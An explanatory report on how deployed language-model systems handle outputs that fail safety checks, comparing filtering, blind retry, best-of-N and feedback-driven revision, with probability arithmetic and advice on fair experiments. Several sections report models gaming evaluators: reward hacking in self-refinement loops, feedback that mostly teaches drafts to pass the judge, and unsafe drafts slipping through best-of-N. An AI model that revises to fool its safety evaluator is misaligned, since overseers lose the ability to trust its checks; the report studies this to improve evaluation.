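# Open-loop and closed-loop remediation of unsafe language model outputs at inference time

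## What is the difference between open-loop and closed-loop remediation?

A large language model generates text by sampling, so the same prompt will usually produce different answers each time, and some of them will be false, abusive or dangerous. Many deployed systems therefore check an answer before the user sees it. Remediation is what the system does when an answer fails the check. It happens at inference time, meaning while the model is in use, without changing the model's weights. The system can withhold the answer, request a new one, or send back the result of the check so that a model can correct what it wrote.

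In *open-loop remediation*, the system withholds an answer or asks for a new one without giving the model any information from the evaluation. In *closed-loop remediation*, the system returns the evaluation, a model uses it to revise the answer, and the system checks the revision. The names come from control engineering, and *RAIL Guard* (Verma, Prasun and Kumar, 2026) used them to compare the two approaches directly. The practical question is whether returning the evaluation improves answers enough to justify the added complexity, since asking again is simple and doesn't require an evaluator that can produce explanations.

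### From the prompt to the verdict

In a hypothetical case, someone asks a health assistant how much paracetamol to take for a headache. The prompt consists of this question and the developer's standing instructions. The model that answers, called the *generator*, writes that an adult can take two 500 mg tablets every four to six hours. This is a normal dose, but the answer leaves out the daily maximum of eight tablets. Someone who took two tablets every four hours, day and night, would take twelve in a day.

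The answer then goes to an *evaluator*, which can be a trained classifier, an ordinary program or another language model. Guardrails AI's *Validator OnFail Actions*, a documentation page for an open-source checking library, uses as its example a validator, an ordinary program that searches for two swear words. NVIDIA's *LLM Self-Check* describes a check that asks a language model, yes or no, whether the output is illegal, unethical or harmful to anyone. RAIL Guard, built by Verma and colleagues, scores an output from 0 to 10 on eight dimensions, including safety, privacy and reliability. In its more thorough mode, a judge model adds an explanation, a list of issues and suggested improvements. The choice of evaluator limits what can happen afterwards, since a yes-or-no check, for example, produces no explanation to return.

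The developer sets a *threshold* that determines whether a score passes or fails. If the paracetamol answer scores 5 for safety, it fails with a threshold of 7 but goes straight to the user with a threshold of 4. Some tools express the threshold less directly, such as Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service for running models, where the developer picks a filter strength. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* gives the example of a high-strength filter that blocks text even when the classifier has only low confidence that the text is harmful.

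The system's next step determines what the user reads. It could deliver the answer anyway, and the user would see a dose with no stated maximum. Bedrock has a setting that records the finding but leaves the text unchanged, so that developers can test a filter before it affects anyone. The system could also block the answer and show a stock refusal, such as NVIDIA's "I'm sorry, I can't respond to that." The user would then receive no unsafe advice, but would still have a headache and may well guess at a dose.

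In a *blind retry*, the system discards the answer and samples another from the original prompt. The new answer is no more likely than the first to mention the eight-tablet limit, because the prompt is the same. The system repeats this until an answer passes or the attempts run out.

In closed-loop remediation, the generator gets its answer back with a *report*, which in this example is a note that the daily maximum is missing. If the revision works, the user reads that an adult can take two 500 mg tablets every four to six hours, up to eight in 24 hours, and should check whether any other medicine they are taking contains paracetamol. If it doesn't work, the loop runs again. AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application*, which covers a checker that tests answers against written policy rules, recommends a hard limit, typically of two to five iterations. After that, the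 application still has to make an open-loop decision, either returning the best attempt with a warning or blocking it and showing a fallback message.

Two more methods are open-loop. In *best-of-N selection*, the generator writes several answers to the same prompt, the evaluator scores them all, and the system delivers the one with the highest score. If one answer in five states the limit, the user probably gets that one. Best-of-N always generates all N answers, whereas a blind retry stops at the first one that passes. The other method is a programmed edit. Guardrails AI's toy validator turns "damn you!" into "you!", and similar code can mask a card number. This is a form of filtering, since no model receives the evaluation. It suits text that contains something it shouldn't, but deletion can't supply a missing warning.

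### How much of the evaluation reaches the next draft

Closed-loop systems differ considerably in what they send back. The table orders the methods by how much of the evaluation reaches the model that writes the next output. The wording for the paracetamol case is invented.

| What the model receives | Method | Paracetamol example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Filter, blind retry, best-of-N | The original question again, or no further request |
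| The bare fact of failure | Instruction to revise | "This answer failed a check. Revise it." |
| A numerical score | Revision from a score | "Safety: 5 out of 10. Revise the answer." |
| A list of failed requirements | Revision from a list | "Missing: daily maximum; warning about other medicines." |
| A full explanation | Revision from a critique | "Two tablets every four hours comes to twelve a day. The adult maximum is eight, so state it." |

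Compared with giving no feedback, telling a model only that its answer failed usually changes two things at once, because the model also gets the answer to reread. Rereading alone might lead it to add the missing limit. Some experiments therefore include a *revise-only control*, in which the model is told to revise but gets no report of failure, so that any further gain with the report must come from the report.

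A score also shows how bad the answer was and, over several rounds, whether the revisions are helping. However, it doesn't show what to change. A safety score of 5 could result from a missing maximum dose, a wrong dose or an alarming tone.

A list of failed requirements does give that hint. Guardrails AI has a "reask" action that works at this level by building a new prompt from the validator's error message, which names the failed criterion. Pydantic's *Input, Output & Tool Guardrails*, documentation for an agent-building toolkit, describes an equivalent that sends the output back with an instruction from the developer's own check, such as a request to include at least one source citation.

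AWS recommends giving the model something close to a full explanation. Its suggested rewriting prompt contains the original response, the premises and claims that the checker extracted from it, and the policy rules that the claims contradict. The checker's "satisfiable" result fits the paracetamol answer fairly well. The checker returns this result when a response is correct under some conditions but not all, and includes a scenario in which the claim is false. If the policy had a rule about the daily maximum, that scenario could be a user who has already taken eight tablets today, which would give the model the missing condition.

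The table ranks methods by how much information they give the model, so the bottom row is not necessarily the best. Information helps only when it is correct and the model can act on it. Verma and colleagues attribute the advantage of feedback over block-and-retry (their name for blind retry) to telling the model which dimensions failed and why. That hypothesis is reasonable, but testing it requires an experiment that varies only the report.

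Some cases are near the border between open-loop and closed-loop remediation. *SafeGPT* (Desai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for company use that responds to a violation by rephrasing the text or regenerating it under additional constraints. Suppose a system discards the paracetamol draft but adds "state the daily maximum" to the prompt before sampling again. The next draft is new, as in a blind retry, but the process is closed-loop on the definitions used here because the content of the verdict has reached the generator.

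### Who does the revising

Designs differ in how much information the reviser receives and in what revises the output. In *self-repair*, the model that wrote the failing output revises it, while other designs use a separate rewriter. RAIL Guard supports both. It can send the failing text and the per-dimension feedback to a dedicated safety-tuned model, or return the evaluation to the customer's application, which then uses the original model or a different one.

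A separate rewriter can specialise. In *Bridging the Safety Gap*, Han, Avestimehr and He (2025) trained one small model to detect and explain hallucinations (fabricated or unsupported statements), and another to correct the text using those explanations. They corrected only hallucinated answers. Their system rejects unsafe user requests because, they reasoned, an unsafe query should be stopped whatever its particular risk.

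A separate rewriter may not know what the original model knew, so AWS advises developers to include the retrieved documents or the policy rules in every rewriting request. A rewriter tuned for caution could also satisfy the evaluator without helping the user. For example, "Ask a pharmacist how much to take" might pass a check for doses given without a warning, because it gives no dose, but it would leave the user little better off than a refusal. The weakness of self-repair is that the model that overlooked the daily maximum must now add it. If a comparison changes both the reviser and the feedback, it is unclear which one produced the result.

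### The terms from control theory

In control engineering, an open-loop controller acts without measuring the effect of its action. A toaster, for example, runs for its set time whatever the colour of the bread. A closed-loop controller measures the effect and adjusts its action, as a thermostat does when it switches the heating on or off according to the room temperature.

By that standard, an engineer could fairly call a blind retry feedback, since the system measures each output and uses the result to decide whether to try again. This report classes it as open-loop because the label depends on what the generator receives, and in a blind retry the generator receives only the original prompt. Let *x* be the prompt, *y*ₖ the *k*-th output and *r*ₖ the report on that output. A blind retry draws every output from the same distribution, *p*(*y* | *x*), so the tenth attempt uses no more information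 than the first. Closed-loop remediation draws the next output from *p*(*y* | *x*, *y*ₖ, *r*ₖ). This distribution changes with each output and report, but whether the change makes acceptable outputs more likely is an empirical question.

Control theory also has an established device called the *safety filter*, which *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) defines as having three parts. A monitor evaluates whether a proposed action preserves safety, a fallback policy supplies a recovery action, and an intervention scheme switches to the fallback when the monitor's value drops to zero or below. In the paper's version, the monitor estimates whether the system can still avoid failure later on, rather than whether the text looks harmful now. The paper observes that guardrails for language models typically have a monitor but no recovery policy. They usually fall back on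 refusal, which isn't always safe. An agent that declines to steer a car as it approaches an obstacle at speed can cause a crash by doing nothing. A safety filter is not the same as closed-loop remediation, because it can replace the agent's action with a safe one without telling the agent why.

### Where the methods came from

The two approaches have separate origins. Filtering comes from content moderation, where a classifier labels text and other software acts on the label. Meta's Llama Guard, released in 2023, extended this method to conversations with language models by fine-tuning a language model as the classifier. Han and colleagues note that it builds on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and adapts to different sets of safety categories.

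Revision came from research on critique. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022, a model criticised its own answers against written principles and then rewrote them. The rewritten answers served as training data, so, as Verma and colleagues point out, the loop ran during training rather than while users were waiting. Self-Refine (2023) moved the loop to inference time. One model drafts an answer, comments on it and revises it, with no further training. Other researchers applied similar loops to computer code. Closed-loop remediation combines the pass-or-fail gate from moderation with the critique from self-revision.

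### What current tools do when a check fails

When a final text answer fails a check, the tools' documentation mostly describes stopping. NVIDIA's self-check returns its stock refusal and stops, and a Bedrock filter set to block replaces the answer with a prepared message. OpenAI's *Guardrails*, written for the company's toolkit for building agents, says that a failed output check throws an error and halts the run. Pydantic's block also raises an error, on the grounds that the model has already produced something unfit to show and the calling program must decide what to do next, though a developer can choose "retry" to send the output back with an instruction. AWS's rule-based checker is the exception. It never blocks anything itself, and its documentation recommends the rewriting loop. Guardrails AI offers reasking, but its *Error and Remediation* advises developers to switch to errors as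 their applications grow more complex, because errors let the program take different paths depending on which checks failed. Reasking also doesn't work with streaming, where words appear on the user's screen as the model produces them.

Tool calls, the actions that an agent takes through other software, are handled differently. When a Pydantic check blocks a call, the agent receives the refusal in place of the tool's result and can explain the problem or try another approach. OpenAI's toolkit can also reject a call with a message, such as one telling the agent to remove secrets first. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* adds the option of pausing until a person approves a sensitive action. None of these lists of built-in responses to unacceptable content includes blind retry, so a developer who wants it has to write it in the code that catches the error.

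## How much can filtering and blind retrying achieve on their own?

A developer can estimate how well a blind retry loop will work from three numbers: the chance *p* that a draft is safe, the chance *a* that the evaluator rejects a safe draft, and the chance *b* that it accepts an unsafe one. This estimate is the baseline that feedback has to beat, and it can be high because a second draft is often safe even when the first was not.

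### The arithmetic of retrying

A draft can pass by being safe and avoiding a false alarm, or by being unsafe and slipping through. The chance that the evaluator accepts any one draft is therefore

*q* = *p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*b*.

The system blocks the request only if every draft fails. In a blind retry, the drafts for a given prompt are independent of one another, so the chance that the evaluator accepts one of *k* drafts is 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ. Plain filtering is the case *k* = 1. Among the accepted drafts, the unsafe share is

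(1 − *p*)*b* / *q*.

The number of attempts doesn't appear in this expression, so a third draft that passes is exactly as likely to be unsafe as a first draft that passes.

Suppose half of all drafts are safe (*p* = 0.5) and the evaluator makes each kind of mistake one time in ten (*a* = *b* = 0.1). Then *q* is 0.5, and 10,000 requests turn out as follows.

| Drafts allowed | Safe answers delivered | Unsafe answers delivered | Requests blocked |
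|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (filter only) | 4,500 | 500 | 5,000 |
| 2 | 6,750 | 750 | 2,500 |
| 3 | 7,875 | 875 | 1,250 |
| No limit | 9,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

A tenth of the delivered answers are unsafe in every row, but the number of unsafe answers rises from 500 with a filter to 875 with three drafts because fewer requests end in a block. Each round of retrying replaces some blocks with answers, nine safe ones for every unsafe one. That is probably worthwhile for a chatbot that occasionally swears. If an unsafe answer does more than nine times as much harm as a safe answer does good, the developer shouldn't retry, or even deliver a first draft that passes the filter.

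In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) proves the same formula for a system that writes all its drafts at once and picks at random among the accepted ones. Stopping at the first accepted draft therefore doesn't lower the success rate. In his simulations on programming problems, stopping early saved 5% to 25% of the computing budget with about the same success rate.

A filter without retries can also do damage through *a*. Iyengar studied an agent that repairs bugs in real software, with a language model judging each repair. When the agent had one attempt per bug, discarding repairs that the judge scored below 0.5 cut the share of bugs fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some good repairs and the agent couldn't try again.

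### What feedback has to change

Suppose that the first drafts have failed and the system allows three more for each request. If *p* is 0.5 for every prompt, an earlier failure doesn't change the odds for the next draft, and blind retry rescues 87.5% of the requests. The table compares this with two hypothetical kinds of feedback. For simplicity, *a* stays at 0.1 and each kind of feedback has the same effect on all three revisions.

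| Method | *p* | *b* | Accepted within three drafts | Unsafe share of accepted | Safe answers per 10,000 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind retry | 0.5 | 0.1 | 87.5% | 10% | 7,875 |
| Feedback that makes drafts safer | 0.8 | 0.1 | 98.2% | 2.7% | 9,559 |
| Feedback that mostly helps drafts pass | 0.6 | 0.5 | 98.2% | 27% | 7,169 |

In the last row, feedback makes the drafts slightly safer, but it also shows the writer how to pass the evaluator, as can happen when a model revises repeatedly against a judge. Half of the unsafe drafts now pass, so users get more unsafe answers and fewer safe ones than with blind retry. The convergence rate is the same in the last two rows because it depends only on *q*, which is 0.74 in both. Distinguishing them requires a second check that the writer hasn't been revising against.

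The ratio of safe to unsafe answers among those accepted is *p*(1 − *a*) to (1 − *p*)*b*. If *a* doesn't change, feedback makes the delivered answers safer only when the odds of a safe draft, *p*/(1 − *p*), grow by a larger factor than *b*, the share of unsafe drafts that are accepted. Raising *p* from 0.5 to 0.8 while *b* stays the same multiplies the odds by four, so the delivered answers become safer. Raising *p* from 0.5 to 0.6 multiplies the odds by only 1.5, so the delivered answers become less safe if *b* grows fivefold.

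### Why retries stall

The analysis so far assumes that every prompt has the same *p*, which overstates how well retrying works when *p* varies. With a perfect evaluator and *p* = 0.5 on every prompt, three drafts produce a safe answer 87.5% of the time. If half the prompts have *p* = 0.9 and the other half 0.1, the average is still 0.5, but three drafts succeed only 63.5% of the time. The success rate is 99.9% on the easy prompts and 27.1% on the hard ones.

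Remediation deals only with drafts that failed, so its mix of prompts is even less favourable. Out of 1,000 prompts in this example, 50 easy ones and 450 hard ones fail on the first draft. Because nine in ten of the failures are hard, a fresh draft has an 18% chance of being safe, and three further drafts rescue only 34% of the requests. A developer who measured *p* on ordinary traffic would have expected them to rescue 87.5%.

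Retrying solves fewer problems than the average success rate suggests when some problems are much harder than others. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, solves problems from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries at each would solve 96% of them. The figure calculated from the measured rate for each problem is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

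Models also respond less consistently to some harmful requests than to others. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, changing the random seed and the temperature (which controls how random the sampling is). A judge model labelled every response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests produced responses with more than one label. For the rest, all 20 responses received the same label, and a few blind retries would probably not have changed it.

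This is less discouraging than it looks, because most of the unchanging responses were refusals, which don't need a retry. Requests that drew more compliance also tended to draw more mixed responses, so retrying may fix safety failures more often than it solves hopeless maths problems. But when a retry produces a safe response to a harmful request, that response will often be a refusal, which the filter could have supplied immediately. Retrying is more useful when the request is legitimate and the draft was careless, as in the paracetamol case.

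A blind retry at temperature zero usually produces the same draft again, because the model nearly always picks its most likely next word. Only 5% to 12% of the requests in Larsen's test received different labels with different seeds at that setting, and some of that variation came from inconsistency in the judge. At temperature 1.0, the range was about 12% to 24%.

Blind retrying also uses up its budget on hard prompts. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) compares two ways to allocate a fixed number of attempts on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with a perfect evaluator. When the budget averaged one attempt per problem, retrying each problem until it succeeded solved 33.6% of them, while moving on after each failure solved 81.3%. With three attempts per problem, the figures were 98.3% and 99.0%. A service with many users can't abandon difficult prompts, but it can set a low cap on retries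 so that a few prompts that keep failing don't use up its capacity.

### The limit set by an imperfect evaluator

Retrying can also raise the share of accepted answers that are unsafe when prompts differ in difficulty and the evaluator is imperfect. For the same easy and hard prompts, with *a* and *b* back at 0.1, an accepted draft is unsafe about 1% of the time on an easy prompt and 50% of the time on a hard one. After one draft per prompt, 10% of accepted answers are unsafe, as before. The share rises to 16% with up to three drafts and 24% with up to ten, because the later acceptances come mostly from hard prompts. The constant unsafe share derived above therefore holds for a single prompt but not for a mix of easy and hard ones.

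Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in computer code. They sampled programs for HumanEval, a set of Python exercises, and accepted those that passed its original tests. They then used a larger set of tests to check which accepted programs were correct. Programs that took more attempts to find were more likely to be wrong. They also calculated the best number of attempts when each wrong program delivered carried a penalty. With a penalty of four times the value of a correct program, the best number was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, even though the attempts carried no penalty. With a high enough penalty, the best number of attempts was zero.

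A small model in the paper's appendix reproduces the effect. In the version fitted to Llama 3.1 8B, 42% of the tasks are hard. The generator succeeds on 87% of attempts at easy tasks and 13% of attempts at hard ones, and the evaluator accepts every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, a single rejection raises the probability that the task is hard from 42% to 83%. After two rejections, the system has a 15% chance of accepting a correct program on the third attempt and a 21% chance of accepting a wrong one. If accepting a wrong program does as much harm as accepting a correct one does good, the system should stop after two attempts.

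More attempts can't remove an error that the evaluator can't detect. Stroebl and colleagues conclude that a weak model can't outperform a much stronger one by retrying, since even its accepted programs are correct less often than the strong model's first attempt. Their measurements are on code, and they assume that the evaluator never rejects a correct program. The limit on accuracy follows from algebra, so it also applies to safety, but its level depends on the safety evaluator's error rates.

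Those rates also depend on which model writes the programs. When Iyengar repeated the HumanEval analysis on 17 models, the original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, an older and weaker model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o, which wrote fewer wrong programs. This is consistent with Stroebl's result, because a weak model writes so many wrong programs that a lot of them pass even when *b* is low. But *b* isn't a fixed property of the evaluator, so a developer who measures it on first drafts can't assume that it holds for revisions, which may come from a different model or from the same model after it receives the evaluator's comments.

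When an evaluator returns a score, developers can adjust the threshold an answer must meet to pass. Iyengar tested 19 reward models, which score answers by predicted quality, on maths answers from a larger and a smaller version of Llama 3.1. With a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 passed the larger model's wrong answers more often than the smaller model's. The difference disappeared after he set a separate threshold for each Llama model, so that 90% of its correct answers passed.

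Using more judges is another remedy, but it works only if they make different mistakes. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to one set of maths problems were accepted by at least six of eight language model judges. On those problems, taking the majority verdict of nine judge calls instead of relying on one changed the success rate by between −0.3 and +0.1 percentage points. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the same change raised the success rate by as much as 4.8 points.

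### Best-of-N selection

With perfect scores, best-of-N and a blind retry with *N* attempts both deliver a safe answer whenever at least one of the *N* drafts is safe. With imperfect scores, a retry delivers a typical accepted draft, while best-of-N delivers the highest-scoring one, so its result depends on what kind of draft scores highest.

Submitting the top-scoring answer can help or hurt accuracy. Iyengar compared it with submitting an answer that a judge had accepted. On the maths problems, the top-scoring answer was correct 86% to 93% of the time, against about 81% for the judge-accepted answer. On GPQA, it was correct only about 43% of the time, against 46% to 49% for a single call to a judge.

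*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) analyses systems that remove the drafts a safety filter rejects and then pick the most helpful-looking of the rest. This design can become less safe as the number of drafts, N, grows. Suppose 1% of drafts are unsafe, get past the filter, and score higher for helpfulness than any safe draft can. The system delivers an unsafe answer whenever one of these drafts turns up, which has a probability of 1 − 0.99ᴺ, or about 5% with five drafts, 63% with 100 and 99% with 500. A filter with excellent average accuracy could still fail in this way, for example if it misses a detailed and dangerous answer and the reward model scores detailed answers highly.

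Conversely, their analysis implies that if safe drafts dominate the highest scores, a larger *N* makes an unsafe delivery less likely. A large *N* does reliably bring rare drafts into the pool. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), sampling 10,000 outputs for each of 313 harmful requests raised the number of requests with at least one harmful output by a factor of 6 to 60. Wachi and colleagues also study a selection rule that favours high scores without always taking the highest. This rule limits how far ranking can amplify the filter's mistakes, but an unsafe draft that has passed the filter can still be selected.

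### When feedback should beat another draft

Filtering, retrying and best-of-N all depend on *discrimination*, the ability to tell good outputs from bad. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) distinguish this from *critiquing*, the ability to give feedback that leads to a better output. They describe critiquing with two probabilities: p_cw, the chance that a revision corrects a wrong output, and p_cc, the chance that a correct output stays correct after revision. For a blind retry, both equal *p*, the chance that a single attempt is correct.

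Xie and colleagues simulated a generator that is right 10% of the time. With their strong critic, a revision repairs 30% of wrong outputs and preserves 90% of correct ones. After many rounds of revision, 75% of drafts are correct, compared with 10% when each draft is written from scratch. In the simulation, strong critiquing with a poor discriminator could beat a better discriminator without critiquing.

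In remediation, the system revises only the drafts that the evaluator rejected. If a share *u* of these were actually safe, the next draft is safe with probability *u* × p_cc + (1 − *u*) × p_cw. When false alarms are rare, *u* is close to zero, so this probability is close to p_cw. Feedback should then beat retrying if p_cw is greater than *p*, meaning that a revision is more likely to repair an unsafe draft than the generator is to write a safe one from scratch, provided that *b* doesn't rise enough to cancel the gain.

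The relevant *p* is the one for prompts that have already failed. In the example with easy and hard prompts, that was 18%, so a critic that repairs 30% of unsafe drafts is worth using even though 30% is below the 50% average for fresh drafts. Feedback can help most when the generator keeps making the same mistake. Pointing out a missing daily maximum is likely to work better than asking again if the generator leaves it out nine times in ten, but if the omission happens only one time in ten, the system may as well discard the draft and retry.

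Real critics are much weaker than the simulated one. Xie and colleagues tested critics on programming contest problems, where the generator, Qwen2.5-Coder, solved 7.9% at the first attempt. When the same model criticised its own solutions, revision fixed wrong solutions to 2.3% of all the problems and broke correct solutions to 1.8%, for a total of 8.4% solved. With a critic trained to criticise solutions, revision fixed 4.7% and broke 0.9%, raising the total to 11.8%. When Qwen without this training criticised solutions by GPT-4o, a stronger generator on these problems, revision broke slightly more solutions than it fixed.

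In the terms above, the trained critic's p_cw is about 5%, since it repaired 4.7 of every 92 failures. A fresh draft succeeds more often, at 7.9%, but that figure includes the easy problems, so a blind retry of a problem the model has already failed would succeed less often. It is unclear how much less often, because the results for single and repeated revision include no arm in which the generator blindly retried the failed problems.

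## What must a fair comparison measure and hold fixed?

A fair comparison of feedback with simply trying again needs several *arms*, which are groups of cases that differ only in what the system does after a failure. It must also measure outcomes that matter to users and score them in a way that doesn't favour any arm.

### What to count

A system can reach a convergence rate of 100% by replacing every failing draft with a stock refusal, if the evaluator accepts refusals. The table compares two invented systems that have the same convergence rate and each receive 1,000 legitimate requests. In both, the evaluator rejects 100 first drafts, 30 of which were fine, and lets 20 unsafe ones through.

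| Outcome | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence rate | 90% | 90% |
| Unsafe answers delivered | 23 | 32 |
| Requests left unanswered | 10 | 10 |
| Revised answers that are safe but too vague to help | 3 | 28 |
| Good drafts that remediation spoiled | 1 | 11 |
| Extra model calls | 250 | 480 |

System B delivers more unsafe answers, helps fewer users and costs nearly twice as much. Remediation couldn't have prevented 20 of the unsafe answers in each column, because their first drafts passed the check. An experiment that starts from failing drafts excludes these answers, so it should also report its results per request. A large gain among failing drafts can be much smaller per request. In the study by Verma and colleagues, 426 of 4,276 outputs failed, or 10%. At that failure rate, raising convergence from 50% to 90% would cut the share of blocked requests from 5% to 1%.

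A fair comparison must measure utility separately from safety. Verma and colleagues used a separate judge model, GPT-5.2, to rate each output from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, specificity, actionability, completeness and tone, and averaged the five ratings. For an agent, the equivalent is the share of legitimate tasks it completes. The average rating should count each blocked request as a 1, because otherwise a system that blocks every difficult request would look more useful than one that attempts them.

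Researchers should also count what revisions break separately from what they fix. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, had two models revise answers to prompts with requirements that a program can check. When a judge that couldn't see the prompt reported the failures to fix, the revisions fixed 90 requirements and broke 331. The judge had wrongly reported 185 of those 331 as failures, and the other 146 broke during edits aimed at something else. A more accurate evaluator would prevent the damage from false reports, while preventing the side effects calls for a more careful reviser.

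### When one evaluator advises and scores

Suppose the evaluator in the paracetamol example wrongly treats any mention of a pharmacist as an adequate warning. It reports that the answer lacks an adequate warning, the model adds "ask your pharmacist", and the answer passes with the daily maximum still missing. A blind retry would pass this way only by chance. If the same evaluator also scores the experiment, the false pass counts as an improvement and biases the comparison in favour of the closed-loop arm.

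*Reward hacking* means raising a score without improving what the score is meant to measure. Researchers knew it mainly from training, but two groups described it in feedback loops in 2024. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) started with 23 college application essays. One copy of a model commented on each essay and scored it out of 10, another copy rewrote it, and the loop ran for five rounds. Human raters scored the essays using the same rubric. With GPT-3.5, the model's scores climbed well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. A separate group led by Alexander Pan measured a side effect instead. As a model revised tweets to attract more engagement, the tweets became more toxic.

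The shared conversation seems to have caused much of the inflation in the essay experiment. Another copy of GPT-3.5, given each essay on its own, produced scores close to the human ones. The gap between the loop's judge and the humans was also no longer statistically significant when the writer and judge received different numbers of earlier rounds. GPT-4 inflated its scores less. Both models are now old, so these effects may differ in size in current systems.

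More recent work shows that telling a judge about earlier rounds can also lower its scores. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with a pass mark of 4. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave a randomly chosen previous score below 4. This note lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores for the same texts by an average of 0.7 points and its acceptance rate by 22 percentage points. GPT-4.1's acceptance rate fell by 14 percentage points, while two of the Llama models showed no clear change in acceptance. A warning to disregard the note didn't reduce the shift in scores in the case the researchers tested.

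In a remediation experiment, a judge that saw a history for revisions but not for blind retries would be biased against the revisions. The final judge should therefore see only the request, the text and the scoring rules, not the round number or any earlier score.

### Independent ways to score the result

The cleanest solution is to score the final text with a program. Kumar and colleagues did this because correlated errors between a feedback judge and a scoring judge "would be registered as improvement". Their program checked the requirements in each prompt, or compared the answer to a maths problem with the answer key. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used one program both to write the report and to score the result. This causes no problem in their tasks because the checks are exact, so if the report asks for 12 more words, the text is 12 words short.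 In safety work, a program can check whether a reply contains a particular card number or whether an agent deleted a file, but not whether medical advice is sound.

The next option is a second evaluator outside the loop. It is less useful the more often it misses the same unsafe texts as the first. Suppose each evaluator misses 10% of unsafe texts, and the loop has accepted 20 unsafe revisions that the first evaluator missed. If the evaluators' misses were independent, the second would catch 18 of the 20. If their misses have a correlation of *ρ*, the second misses a share of 0.1 + 0.9*ρ* of the texts the first missed. With *ρ* = 0.56, that share is 60%, so the second would catch only eight.

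A correlation that high is realistic for leading models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56 on RewardBench, a general test of judges, and 0.60 on PKU-SafeRLHF, which concerns safety. The models compared responses rather than passing or failing each one, so these figures are only a rough guide to *ρ* for a safety evaluator.

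Using another company's model as a second evaluator doesn't necessarily avoid shared errors. On RewardBench, leading models from different companies shared errors about as much as different Gemini models did, with correlations of 0.42 and 0.40. Pairing a leading model with a small open-weight one lowered the correlation to 0.07. But the small models were much less accurate, averaging 66% on RewardBench against 92% for the three leading models. Evaluators of different types can share errors too. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that language model judges repeated nearly all of a decision model's confident errors. Before relying on a second evaluator, a researcher should therefore run both on some examples with trusted labels and check how far their mistakes overlap.

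A scoring judge can also favour one closed-loop method over another if it makes the same errors as the model that method uses. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, particularly models from the same provider or family. The judge accepts a wrong answer when it would have given the same one. If self-repair used one company's model and the separate rewriter used another's, a judge from either company could inflate the score of the method that used its own company's model.

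Judges can miss real improvements as well. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted errors in answers and had models revise the answers with and without feedback. In cases where Gemini 3 Flash wrote both revisions and only the one with feedback removed the error, a stronger Gemini model preferred the corrected revision only 54.6% of the time. But when the same judge was told how to fix the error and asked whether the revision had done so, it agreed closely with human annotators (a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement). On feedback from real conversations, where the exact fix was often unknown, the kappa was only 0.24. When researchers know the defect, they should ask the judge whether the revision fixed it rather than which text is better.

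Human ratings are slower and more expensive than automatic scores, but they test whether those scores match human judgment. Pan and colleagues shuffled the versions of all the essays and assigned three raters to each version. No rater saw two versions of the same essay, so they couldn't reward a text for being a later draft. In a remediation study, raters also shouldn't know which arm produced a text. A researcher with a small budget could have people rate a random sample from every arm, including texts that the evaluator accepted on the first attempt.

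The scoring model also has to stay the same from the first draft to the last. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared 12 judges on essays from ENEM, a Brazilian school exam marked from 0 to 1,000, and found that their severity varied by 219 points, so the same pass mark is harder to reach with some judges than with others. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), 93% of the scores had the same value after a minor update from version 3.1 to 3.2 of a Mistral model. Moving the threshold from just below that value to just above it would change almost every result from pass to fail.

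### Regression to the mean

A judge may score the same text differently the second time. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models 50 times which of two good answers was better, shuffling the order of the answers. On average over 29 questions, 13.6% of verdicts disagreed with the same model's majority verdict.

Remediation selects drafts with low scores, and some of those scores are low by chance. If the judge scores the same drafts again, their average will probably rise without any edits, an effect called *regression to the mean*.

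Suppose a draft's true score, the average it would get over many scorings, is 6.8, and the threshold is 7.0. The judge's scores vary around 6.8 in a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.4. The threshold is half a standard deviation above the true score, so the unchanged draft passes a single re-scoring 31% of the time. With three chances, it passes at least once with probability

1 − 0.69³ ≈ 0.67.

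A loop that only rescored drafts without changing them would therefore have a convergence rate of 67% on drafts like this one. Every draft that passed would have a recorded score of at least 7.0, despite its true score of 6.8. Researchers should score accepted texts again after the loop ends, because the score that ended it is biased upwards.

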